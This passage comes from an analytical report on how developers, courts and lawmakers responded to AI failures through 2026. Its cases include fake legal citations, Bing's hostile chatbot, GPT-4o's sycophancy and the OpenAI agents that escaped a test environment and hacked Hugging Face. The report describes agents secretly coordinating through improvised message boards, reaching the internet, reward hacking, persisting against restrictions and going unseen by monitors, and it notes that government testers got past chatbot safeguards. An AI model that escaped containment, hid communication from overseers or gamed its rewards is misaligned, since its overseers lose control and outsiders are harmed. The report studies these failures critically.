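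Courts have given lawyers more reason to check their opponents' filings for fake citations. An ABA Journal report that Kip Currier quotes on his ethics blog describes judges who admonished lawyers for failing to report such citations. In at least two cases, judges refused to award fees or grant relief to lawyers who had kept quiet about them.

The true number of fakes is almost certainly much higher than the recorded number. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many fakes go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they see, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely appear in the databases researchers search.

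### Signs of a decline in 2026

The number of cases may have peaked. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. He also thinks there have not been many cases, "all things considered".

The decline is uncertain because Charlotin keeps finding old cases. His database held 690 cases in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today. Going by the quarterly figures, it now has about 940 from before 2026, and most of the extra 250 were probably older decisions that he found later. The third-quarter figure would need to grow by only 23% to match the first quarter's. The first-quarter figure may grow too, but probably by less, because people have had longer to find cases from that quarter.

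There is independent evidence that the models have improved. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. For *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models and found that these models rarely invented anything.

AI has improved less steadily at legal citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found large gains from GPT-3.5 to the early GPT-4o models, then a setback with GPT-5.1, which invented 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, if errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has about an even chance of containing a fake, and one with 20 has about a 74% chance. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

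Specialised research tools look up real documents before they answer, but they can still make mistakes. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that put the tools' error rate at 17% to 33%. In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin dismisses people who still quote that article, saying that it was out of date when it appeared and that the tools are now much better.

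If better models explain the decline, developers have done more than lawyers to reduce this failure. That is still a success for learning from deployment, although the numbers didn't start to fall until about three years after a famous case. The drawback, which we would expect from the experiments on complacency, is that a lawyer who hasn't seen a fake citation for months has less reason to look for one.

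Other errors may not be declining. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports the fall in cases and a warning that AI's risks in litigation now extend beyond invented material. Hicks describes a range from fake cases to arguments that "quietly hurt the client". Some of the less obvious errors were there from the start. Charlotin's entry for Mata lists seven misrepresentations of case law as well as ten invented cases. Discovering that a case doesn't exist takes seconds, but discovering that a brief misdescribes a real case requires reading the case. If fake cases fell but misdescribed ones did not, the result would resemble the selection argument's table, in which nearly all the remaining flaws are hidden.

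### Who makes the mistake again

Most of the cases come from people who had little chance to learn from Mata. Hicks notes that the majority worldwide involve people representing themselves. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the English barrister Matthew Lee (2026) attributes 64% of his 100 British entries to such people and 18% to lawyers, though AI use is only suspected in some entries. Many people who represent themselves will go to court only once. They may never have heard of Mata, and they won't have another case in which to apply what they learned from their own mistake.

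So the same failure can recur even if everyone who makes it learns from it. A profession can train its members, but a chatbot's users change all the time, and new ones may not have read about earlier failures. A fix in the model reaches all users at once. In February 2025 Lee knew of only two or three British cases and assumed that better technology would soon end the problem. He now writes that he was "proved wrong".

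Charlotin's database lists cases rather than lawyers, so it doesn't directly measure how often lawyers reoffend. Individual stories show that being caught doesn't always prevent a repeat. Mike Masnick of Techdirt reported in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that cited more fake cases.

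The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude, which had made the errors, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or distorted quotations, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

Fines may not deter many others. In Langham's figures, about 19% of American cases from 2025 led to a monetary sanction, compared with 9% from the first seven months of 2026. Referrals for discipline fell from 11% to 3%. Judges may have become more lenient, but the mix of cases may also have shifted towards people without lawyers, and some recent cases may still lead to penalties.

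Some firms have changed their procedures. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming fined three lawyers over a filing against Walmart in which eight of the nine cited cases were fake. One of them, at the large firm Morgan & Morgan, had used the firm's own AI tool. The firm then added a box that its lawyers must tick to acknowledge the tool's limits before they use it. The box is a warning, and in the Berlin experiments a warning changed people's behaviour much less than meeting an actual error did. Requiring someone other than the author to open every cited case would be slower but more likely to work. There are no published figures comparing firms before and after such changes, so it is hard to say which help.

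### The same failure in science

Scientific papers allow cleaner measurement than court cases, because researchers can apply one detection method to every year and divide by the number of papers. *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, reports that a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University did this for 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing. The team's software compared the titles of 21.6 million references with the records for their digital identifiers. It flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers. Two experts examined 400 of the flagged references and judged 85.8% of them fictitious.

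The share of papers with a suspect reference rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 15.4 in 2025 and 23 in early 2026. The detection software was the same throughout, so better detection can't explain the rise, but wider use of AI can. If the share of authors who wrote with AI rose fourfold, the error rate among those authors would have stayed about the same. The study could not establish which of the fake references came from AI.

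Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked at 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that about 147,000 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. Preprint sites and journals removed only a fraction of them. An opponent in court has a good reason to look for fake citations, but hardly anyone has such a reason to check every reference in a scientific paper.

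These figures can be consistent with the finding that models have improved. In UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, Topaz says fabricated references have increased, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. If the error rate halves while use quadruples, the number of errors doubles. Developers learned from this failure, but the public still encountered more fabricated references each year.

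### Sydney

Invented citations come from millions of separate conversations with different users. But when a chatbot's behaviour is faulty for everyone, the developer can act alone and usually does so quickly.

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a first group of users on 7 February 2023. Within days the chatbot, also known as "Sydney", had threatened some of them and urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. On 15 February Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the system. On 17 February, ten days after launch, it addressed the problem by limiting each conversation to five exchanges and each user to 50 exchanges a day.

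The limit kept people from reaching the conditions in which the failure appeared, but it did not remove the cause. Microsoft raised the limit in stages over the following months as it adjusted the system, and the threats did not return on anything like the same scale. These measures fixed the publicised behaviour quickly, and the fix lasted.

A limited trial had given some warning. In November 2022 a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum that a chatbot called Sydney was rude and argumentative. Either the complaint didn't reach the people preparing the launch, or they didn't take it seriously. The engineers' warnings after the Davis-Besse incident also went unheeded. A slower release would have helped only if somebody at Microsoft had used the extra time to read the complaints.

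Bing's chatbot had shown that a chatbot can behave well in short tests and badly in long conversations, but that lesson apparently did not carry over very well. By August 2025, the consequences were more serious than they had been with Bing. That month OpenAI, whose model had powered Bing's chatbot, acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew longer.

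### GPT-4o and the flattery that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with whatever they said. People posted examples in which it praised absurd business plans and supported a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day.

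A few days later, OpenAI published an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened another one that kept flattery in check. This closely matches Wentworth's prediction about training on human ratings.

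Before the release, the standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression, so it relied on the test results and user feedback and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

Extra time alone would therefore not have helped much. Users liked the model, so even after six months it would have passed just as easily a trial that measured whether they liked it. OpenAI needed to measure something else or be more willing to listen to its testers.

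OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' judgment, let some users try new versions early, and treat behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block a launch. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on a test designed to provoke them.

The harm also appeared to extend beyond the April episode. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicide. He had died on 11 April, two weeks before the update that caused the scandal. More families filed similar lawsuits that November, some over delusions that the chatbot had allegedly reinforced. If the allegations are right, the version that OpenAI restored, or one much like it, could already seriously harm vulnerable people, and the rollback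 removed the obvious flattery but left a subtler form in place.

User demand also worked against the repair. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It did not withdraw the model from ChatGPT until February 2026. Some users were attached to the same qualities that worried critics, whereas few people would want to keep a car with faulty brakes.

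Queen and Zou provide some evidence on whether fixes for sycophancy have transferred. They repeated the experiments behind 50 published findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains. By that standard, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger.

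One expired finding was that models abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But their tendency to praise whatever a user says they prefer had grown stronger. This is probably because developers can easily test whether a model abandons a correct answer, but have no answer key for judging its praise of a poem, for example. The models have improved most where mistakes are easy to score, as the selection argument would predict. The improvement is still real, since six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception had expired.

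The analysis is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed. It follows general trends across eight developers, so it can't show that any particular scandal caused a change.

### What incident totals leave out

The broadest measure of AI failures is the yearly total of recorded incidents. The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, takes its figures from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites the Index's totals of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 143% in two years. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 100 million to 800 million, by OpenAI's count, so recorded incidents per weekly ChatGPT user fell by about 70%.

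Neither calculation is strong evidence about safety. Many of the incidents involve driverless cars, facial recognition or fake videos and have nothing to do with ChatGPT. The totals also depend on what journalists write about, and a newspaper that reported the first lawyer to cite a fake case has little reason to report the thousandth. A count based on press reports can therefore level off while the failure becomes more common.

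Incident trackers also differ in what they count as one incident. OECD's *Generative AI Hallucinations Undermine Legal Proceedings* (2024) is a single entry in another incident monitor. It is based on one news article about several lawsuits and also mentions political deepfakes. Charlotin would list each lawsuit separately.

The larger bias is towards failures that somebody can see and describe. A reporter can quote a chatbot's threat, but a patient who doesn't know that software missed their illness can't tell anyone about it. Williams and Scurrell call the totals severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only of very serious events.

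Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that the most consequential failures of deployed AI are plausible enough to pass for ordinary work. They say people's trust becomes less well calibrated with use, because each satisfactory answer makes them rely on the AI more and severe errors may be too rare to correct this. They call the problem "calibration debt". They offer this as a framework and don't estimate how common such failures are.

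Epic's sepsis tool is one of the few hidden failures for which good numbers exist. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The tool gave an alert in 6,971 stays, only 843 of which involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. On a standard scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

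A count based on press reports would treat all this as one incident, dated to the year of the study, although hospitals had missed patients for years before anyone wrote about it. About one in 18 of the patients without an alert had sepsis, so a hospital that reviewed 100 of them at random would have had a more than 99% chance of finding at least one missed case. The hospital would have needed a larger sample to see that the tool missed more patients than it caught, along with a comparison with the cases it caught, which the Michigan records already contained.

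Epic revised the tool in 2022 to rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, the input that had made it look accurate. Other companies' tools may have similar faults that nobody has looked for. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring after release.

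## The 2026 agent break-ins and what developers and lawmakers did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to do well on the test, and nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI took more than a week to discover what they had done.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also broke into some of OpenAI's internal systems. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) points out that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have done far more harm. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for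 itself and the world.

### What OpenAI had already seen

If companies learn from small failures, they should learn most easily from their own internal ones, because they have all the records. OpenAI had several such failures in the two months before the break-in.

During training in May and June, agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. According to Axios, the staff on call traced it to agents using their improvised message board, but decided the test did not need to stop.

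On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed a known weakness, rebuilt the service and let testing resume. The rebuild incidentally deleted the message board. According to OpenAI's timeline, this work ended on 8 July, the same day that agents regained internet access and set up a new message board.

People at OpenAI noticed each of these failures. One team saw in May that agents had been communicating, but the managers who dealt with the July outage did not realise this, and they repaired the service without understanding what the outage revealed about the models. Similarly, the warnings that engineers wrote after the Davis-Besse incident never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

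OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" (its technical report has the milder "could have"). Hindsight probably makes those signals look clearer than they were. Large companies get many security alerts, and outsiders don't know how many similar ones came to nothing, so they can't tell whether the decision on 27 June was careless or a reasonable guess that turned out badly.

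Inaction on another set of warnings is harder to excuse. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident because they thought OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said no extra precautions followed. If their account is right, OpenAI could have learned from the warnings but was not motivated to.

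Small escapes had also become familiar. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", and that the company always tries to patch them but can't patch everything a creative AI might do. The day before it admitted its part in the break-in, OpenAI described another internal model that had escaped its test environment. When this model ran into a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models would stop.

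A run of escapes, each followed by a patch and a restart, looks like the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. One difference is that NASA's managers reviewed the O-ring damage repeatedly before accepting it, while some of the people who restarted OpenAI's tests did not know what their colleagues had seen.

OpenAI's training scored some failures as successes. In one exercise, an agent that was meant to recreate a program found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. OpenAI found that training had reinforced such cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the main model in the break-in. This is close to what Wentworth feared, because training rewarded a failure that the grading software could not detect.

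### What the break-in could have caused

Companies and governments took many actions on AI in the second half of 2026. Some were already under way in July, and some had several causes.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Could the break-in have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause development if its safeguards are inadequate | No |
| 6 July | Illinois's governor signs an AI audit law | No |
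| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents were responsible | |
| 23 July | Two members of the House introduce a "kill switch" bill | Yes, at least the timing |
| Late July | Technology companies campaign for open-source AI | Partly |
| 2 August | The EU gains powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models | No, the law had already fixed the date |
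| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks | Yes, along with the abilities of its next model |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI model reaches the internet, and OpenAI pauses training again | The second escape caused this pause |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | Probably in part |
| 30 September | The Senate holds a hearing | Probably in part |
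| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Slightly at most |
| 18 November | Two senators warn the White House about AI and cyberattacks | Partly, along with later incidents |

The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its sponsors probably had the idea already, because two days is very little time to write a bill from scratch. Officials were likewise already pressing for a new drug law when the elixir deaths began.

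Other reactions were clearly responses to the break-in. In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how their agents had escaped, and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators separately demanded information in September (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*). Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states told the company to preserve its documents.

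The cause of the calls to slow down is harder to trace. After the break-in, staff at AI companies wrote a letter on the pace of development, and by November the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had all called for a coordinated slowdown. The summer's incidents could have changed their minds, but so could the rapid improvement of their own models.

The break-in also energised people who wanted fewer restrictions. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that dozens of companies, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools to defend against hackers. Days earlier, many of them had signed a letter urging the government not to ban models that anyone can download. Safety advocates drew the opposite conclusion, because downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones and people can strip out their safeguards.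 Both sides could cite the break-in, since Hugging Face had used a downloadable model to fight off the attack.

### Two pauses and a second escape

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models for research runs in which they could execute code. It then paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on the newest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and product work continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, the following week.

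OpenAI's changes to its working practices may matter more than the pauses. The company had software that scanned the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on the tests that led to the break-in. It now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It has also clarified who can stop a test and who can approve a restart.

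For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the staff on call let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed evidence that it was safe to continue if the software rated the alert as severe. The 1938 drug law and the Navy's SUBSAFE programme shifted the burden of proof in the same way. But OpenAI writes and enforces this rule itself, and its executives could relax it when a launch is late.

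OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident to detect the kinds of behaviour it had found there.

OpenAI also learned something about why the agents persisted. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board at the time. OpenAI now rewards models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely. This change is more general than a patch because it could also help in jobs unrelated to hacking.

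On 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published its account of the July incident, another of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI said it contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software faults and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. Some of these let the agents reach the live internet.

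The repairs made over the summer did not prevent a second failure of the same general kind. The second failure seems to have done much less harm than the first, and OpenAI responded by looking for more weaknesses before they harmed anyone else. The company said it had found no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out ways that are harder to exploit.

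OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, without internet access. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this.

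By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, after a broad review of their actions. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests. OpenAI's review counts against the selection argument, because a visible failure led the company to search for hidden ones and it found many. But some of those may have been trivial, and OpenAI began the search only after its agents had harmed another company.

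OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. After the problems with GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI had promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and it apparently kept that promise here. But it was in the middle of a training pause and facing questions from Congress and several states, so it is unclear whether it would make the same choice under less pressure.

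Both pauses were short, and OpenAI chose when to end them. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause. Drug companies that became more cautious after a serious error gradually became less cautious again. In December, the AI companies' new caution was only a few months old.

### The quarrel over the lesson

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) sorts the first reactions into three groups. Enthusiasts were impressed by how capable the models were. People worried about human extinction were both impressed and alarmed by this. Many security specialists thought OpenAI had simply done a bad job of containing its models.

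In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control" because they make the effect of a faulty reward on an assigned task look like a machine acting on its own will. She has audited nuclear plants, which often keep critical systems physically disconnected from the internet. OpenAI's test environment was connected to a service that downloaded software, so in her view it was never properly isolated.

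Others think this misses what was new. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, stressed that the AI itself was the attacker and caused harm although nobody had misused it. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI renewed his call for an international ban on superintelligence. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton complained that few people seemed ready to face the implications.

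Both sides can find support in OpenAI's August account. The company had deliberately switched off safeguards that are on in the models its customers use. When it later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise the company's systems fell more than a hundredfold. That suggests ordinary precautions would have helped a lot.

The safeguards might still not be enough for a company that runs agents on a huge scale. If one run in 1,000 led to a break-in without them and one in 100,000 with them, a million runs would still produce about ten break-ins.

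The same account describes behaviour that a badly sealed environment doesn't explain. Agents with separate tasks pooled their work, and some stopped pursuing their own task to seek access that might be useful to the group. OpenAI found that the break-in had not helped the models score higher, contrary to early reports. Most of the agents already had the answers. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the test would also check how they got the answers, but OpenAI's version did not include that check. Some agents called the activity unethical in their written reasoning and took no part.

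A reader can accept most of both accounts. Security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, regards the incident as a major security failure that OpenAI turned into publicity. He also regards it as an example of the general problem of AI models doing what people ask in ways those people don't expect or want. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, finds some comfort in knowing that the system was cheating on a test and had not chosen a high-level goal of its own, but he still thinks the incident should be a wake-up call.

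The two views lead to different predictions. If poor containment was the whole problem, better engineering should make such incidents rare, but if the models' abilities were the problem, models should keep finding new ways out even as the engineering improves. The evidence from September is mixed. An ordinary configuration mistake allowed the second escape, which fits Khlaaf's view. But OpenAI's agents then found software faults that nobody could have fixed beforehand because nobody knew about them.

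Klonick's own argument is about how the story affects the law. She accepts that the incident was real, but objects that OpenAI described its mistake as proof of its models' power, so the apology also served as an advertisement. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", criticism that takes an industry's grandest claims at face value. Klonick thinks it leads politicians to prepare for an unstoppable machine, when the evidence shows an ordinary company cutting corners.

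She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, liability for harm to outsiders, and security standards for internal testing. She also worries that a poor rule would be hard to replace. Websites still show cookie notices, for example, though people have long known that they achieve little.

The details of the kill switch bill support her view. OpenAI could have shut down its agents at any point, but it did not know what they were doing. It began shutting them down on the day it noticed them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July break-in began inside such a test, and a model that OpenAI had never released did most of the damage. The bill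 might therefore not apply to a repeat of the break-in, even though the break-in explains its timing.

Other evidence counts against Klonick's claim that fear of extinction systematically favours the wrong remedies. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told senators that advanced AI poses "plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and tests of models before companies use them internally, which is close to Klonick's list. The kill switch bill would also make incident reporting mandatory. Klonick also wrote in July, before OpenAI published a long account of its own mistakes, which would work poorly as advertising.

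Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called the attack on his company "mind-blowing" and thanked OpenAI for its help. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that a few days later he asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" about the attack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences. He thinks existing cyber law is largely sufficient.

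The state investigations show that officials can act under current law. But American hacking law generally requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI intended it. Booth reports that no law required OpenAI to disclose the incident either. Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, said that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that the final version dropped this requirement. The final version takes effect only in 2027, so it could not have applied in July. Delangue's company also depends on people being free to share models, so it has reason to prefer the current rules.

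### The outages of November

By the autumn many people were ready to blame AI for any large technical failure. Several then happened within five days. On 12 November Microsoft's email and other services began to fail around the world. The next day the aviation regulator, the FAA, grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. On 16 November customers of JPMorgan Chase and other banks reported problems.

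That evening Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News that AI might be responsible. He was repeating an unnamed technology expert's theory that programs that write and correct their own code set off a "ripple effect" in older systems that can't keep up (Edwards (2026), in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, quotes him at length). Mullin said the theory "kind of makes sense" but offered no technical evidence, as Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) points out. He also said he was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks, but that figure is not an estimate of how likely it is that AI was involved.

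The organisations concerned gave more ordinary explanations.

| Outage | Cause according to officials or the company |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, from 12 November | A bug dating from July, which surfaced after a change to the network |
| FAA, 13 November | A contractor's installation of a router, which overloaded an old communications system |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug that delayed transactions |

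Sean Duffy, the transport secretary, attributed the grounded flights to an overloaded system that was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. He said this disrupted communications and radar at 17 of the FAA's 22 main control centres. Investigators had not yet worked out why installing one router would cause this. The FAA and Microsoft said they saw no sign of malicious activity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is everything just broken?* (2026). PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* describes the incidents as unrelated. On 17 November, a day after his interview, Mullin himself blamed ageing computer systems.

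The most reasonable conclusion so far is that AI did not cause the outages. The official explanations are specific enough for others to check. They don't strictly rule out a role for AI. A programmer might have used it to write the faulty code, for example, and the company might not know or care to mention it. But no one has produced evidence that this happened.

One of the eight conditions that campaigners set for a useful warning is that people believe AI was involved, whether or not it was. The November outages show the drawback of this condition. If a cabinet secretary blames AI for a failure that turns out to be a bad router, people have a reason to doubt the next accusation, even if it is right. That would be a version of the Lemoine effect.

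Microsoft's bug had been in place for about four months before it did any visible harm, like the programming error in the Therac-20. A government that blamed AI for outages like these might neglect the old equipment that caused them. The Los Angeles Times found stranded passengers who suspected a cyberattack or did not believe the official account, so even a correct explanation may not have changed many minds.

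### Congress from the accord to the new majority

The first national response came on 29 September, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that has companies use internal and external auditors to assess safety. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* notes that the accord is voluntary. An external auditor might have asked why OpenAI was not monitoring its tests, but a voluntary accord gives the auditor no power to require an answer.

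On 18 November, amid the outages, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's task force on superintelligence. They warned that AI was helping attackers faster than the country could improve its defences. According to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences*, a news report from the same day, the senators' examples included data breaches at Japanese companies and weaknesses that AI had found in PHP, a programming language many websites use. They also cited a Chinese model that the Canadian firm Cohere had caught trying to connect to a server in China during a test.

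The senators asked for security standards for autonomous agents and for faster development of defensive AI tools. Yudkowsky and Soares expected people to respond to dangerous AI by calling for more AI, as the senators did in their second request. That request may still be sensible, since Hugging Face used AI to detect and contain the attack in July.

In October, Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, both supported a power to shut AI down but rejected slower development, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Guthrie argued that China would not stop. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

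By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals. The kill switch bill was still in committee in late November, although Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress meets in January, when he will join the leadership that decides what the House debates. The rival FRONTIER Act covers audits and incident reports, which are closer to what failed in July. Its original text would have stopped states from adding their own rules on these subjects. In November one of its sponsors outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but had not yet published the text.

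Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They have not agreed on a single bill, and some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan support for bills on the safety of the most advanced models, but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

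Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican House members. Trump has objected to anything that might hold the industry back, and the companies that signed his accord can argue that they already submit to audits.

Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing on AI in response to a deliberate test. At her request, government investigators tried to get Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to help plan attacks, and got past the safeguards of each in less than 12 hours (MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes their report). The tests were too few to compare the four products, but they gave Hassan grounds to act without anyone being hurt.

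It is too early to call the federal response a failure. Congress had already been debating a drug law for four years when doctors reported the first elixir deaths, and it took about eight more months to pass one. Eight months from OpenAI's disclosure would be late March 2027.

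## Opinion polls and use of AI after public failures

A failure like the Hugging Face break-in could make later AI safer by worrying voters, who might then press Congress to act. It could also make people more careful with the AI systems they use. Polls can test the first idea if pollsters asked the same question before and after July 2026, but they provide very little evidence about the second.

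### Before and after the break-in

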